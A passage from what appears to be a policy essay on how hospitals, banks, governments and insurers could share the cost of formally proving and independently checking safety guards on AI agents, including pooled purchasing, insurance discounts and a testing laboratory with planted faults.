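Smaller buyers could combine their demands. Suppose checking a guard for medical agents costs €400,000. One hospital would be unlikely to pay that, but split among 40 hospitals it comes to €10,000 each. They could share a proof of the general program, and each would check its own dose limits and list of doctors, much as railways separate generic software from the data for one line. They would first have to agree on which properties to prove. Banks that set purchasing terms together would also need advice on competition law.

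The US government already has some of the means to require proof. A GSA clause would apply to many agencies' purchases, so a proof requirement there would reach far more suppliers than one in a single agency's contract. In his memorandum, Vought also told the GSA to build a shared collection of standard contract terms and negotiated prices, though only federal agencies can use it.

Insurers could help because they deal with the same risk at many companies. An insurer could offer a bank a lower premium if the bank's payment agent has a proved guard. Suppose the premium is €1 million a year and unapproved large payments make up a fifth of the expected losses. The guard would then justify a discount of up to €200,000, minus an allowance for the chance that one of the proof's assumptions fails. But payment agents are new, so the insurer would have few past losses from which to estimate the share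 due to unapproved payments. It might prefer to make the guard a condition of insurance and leave the premium unchanged.

A shared laboratory could do the checking, as RATP's has done for outside clients. A laboratory that checked AI systems would depend on fees, and if suppliers paid them it would have a reason to be lenient, so it would be safer for the buyers to pay.

The neural-network contest already works a little like such a laboratory. All teams use the same file formats, and their tools run on computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. A laboratory for guards could copy these rules and also plant faults to test whether each supplier's proof fails when it should. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists. A laboratory for guards could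 require such proofs from the start, because proof assistants such as Lean already produce proofs that a separate program can check.
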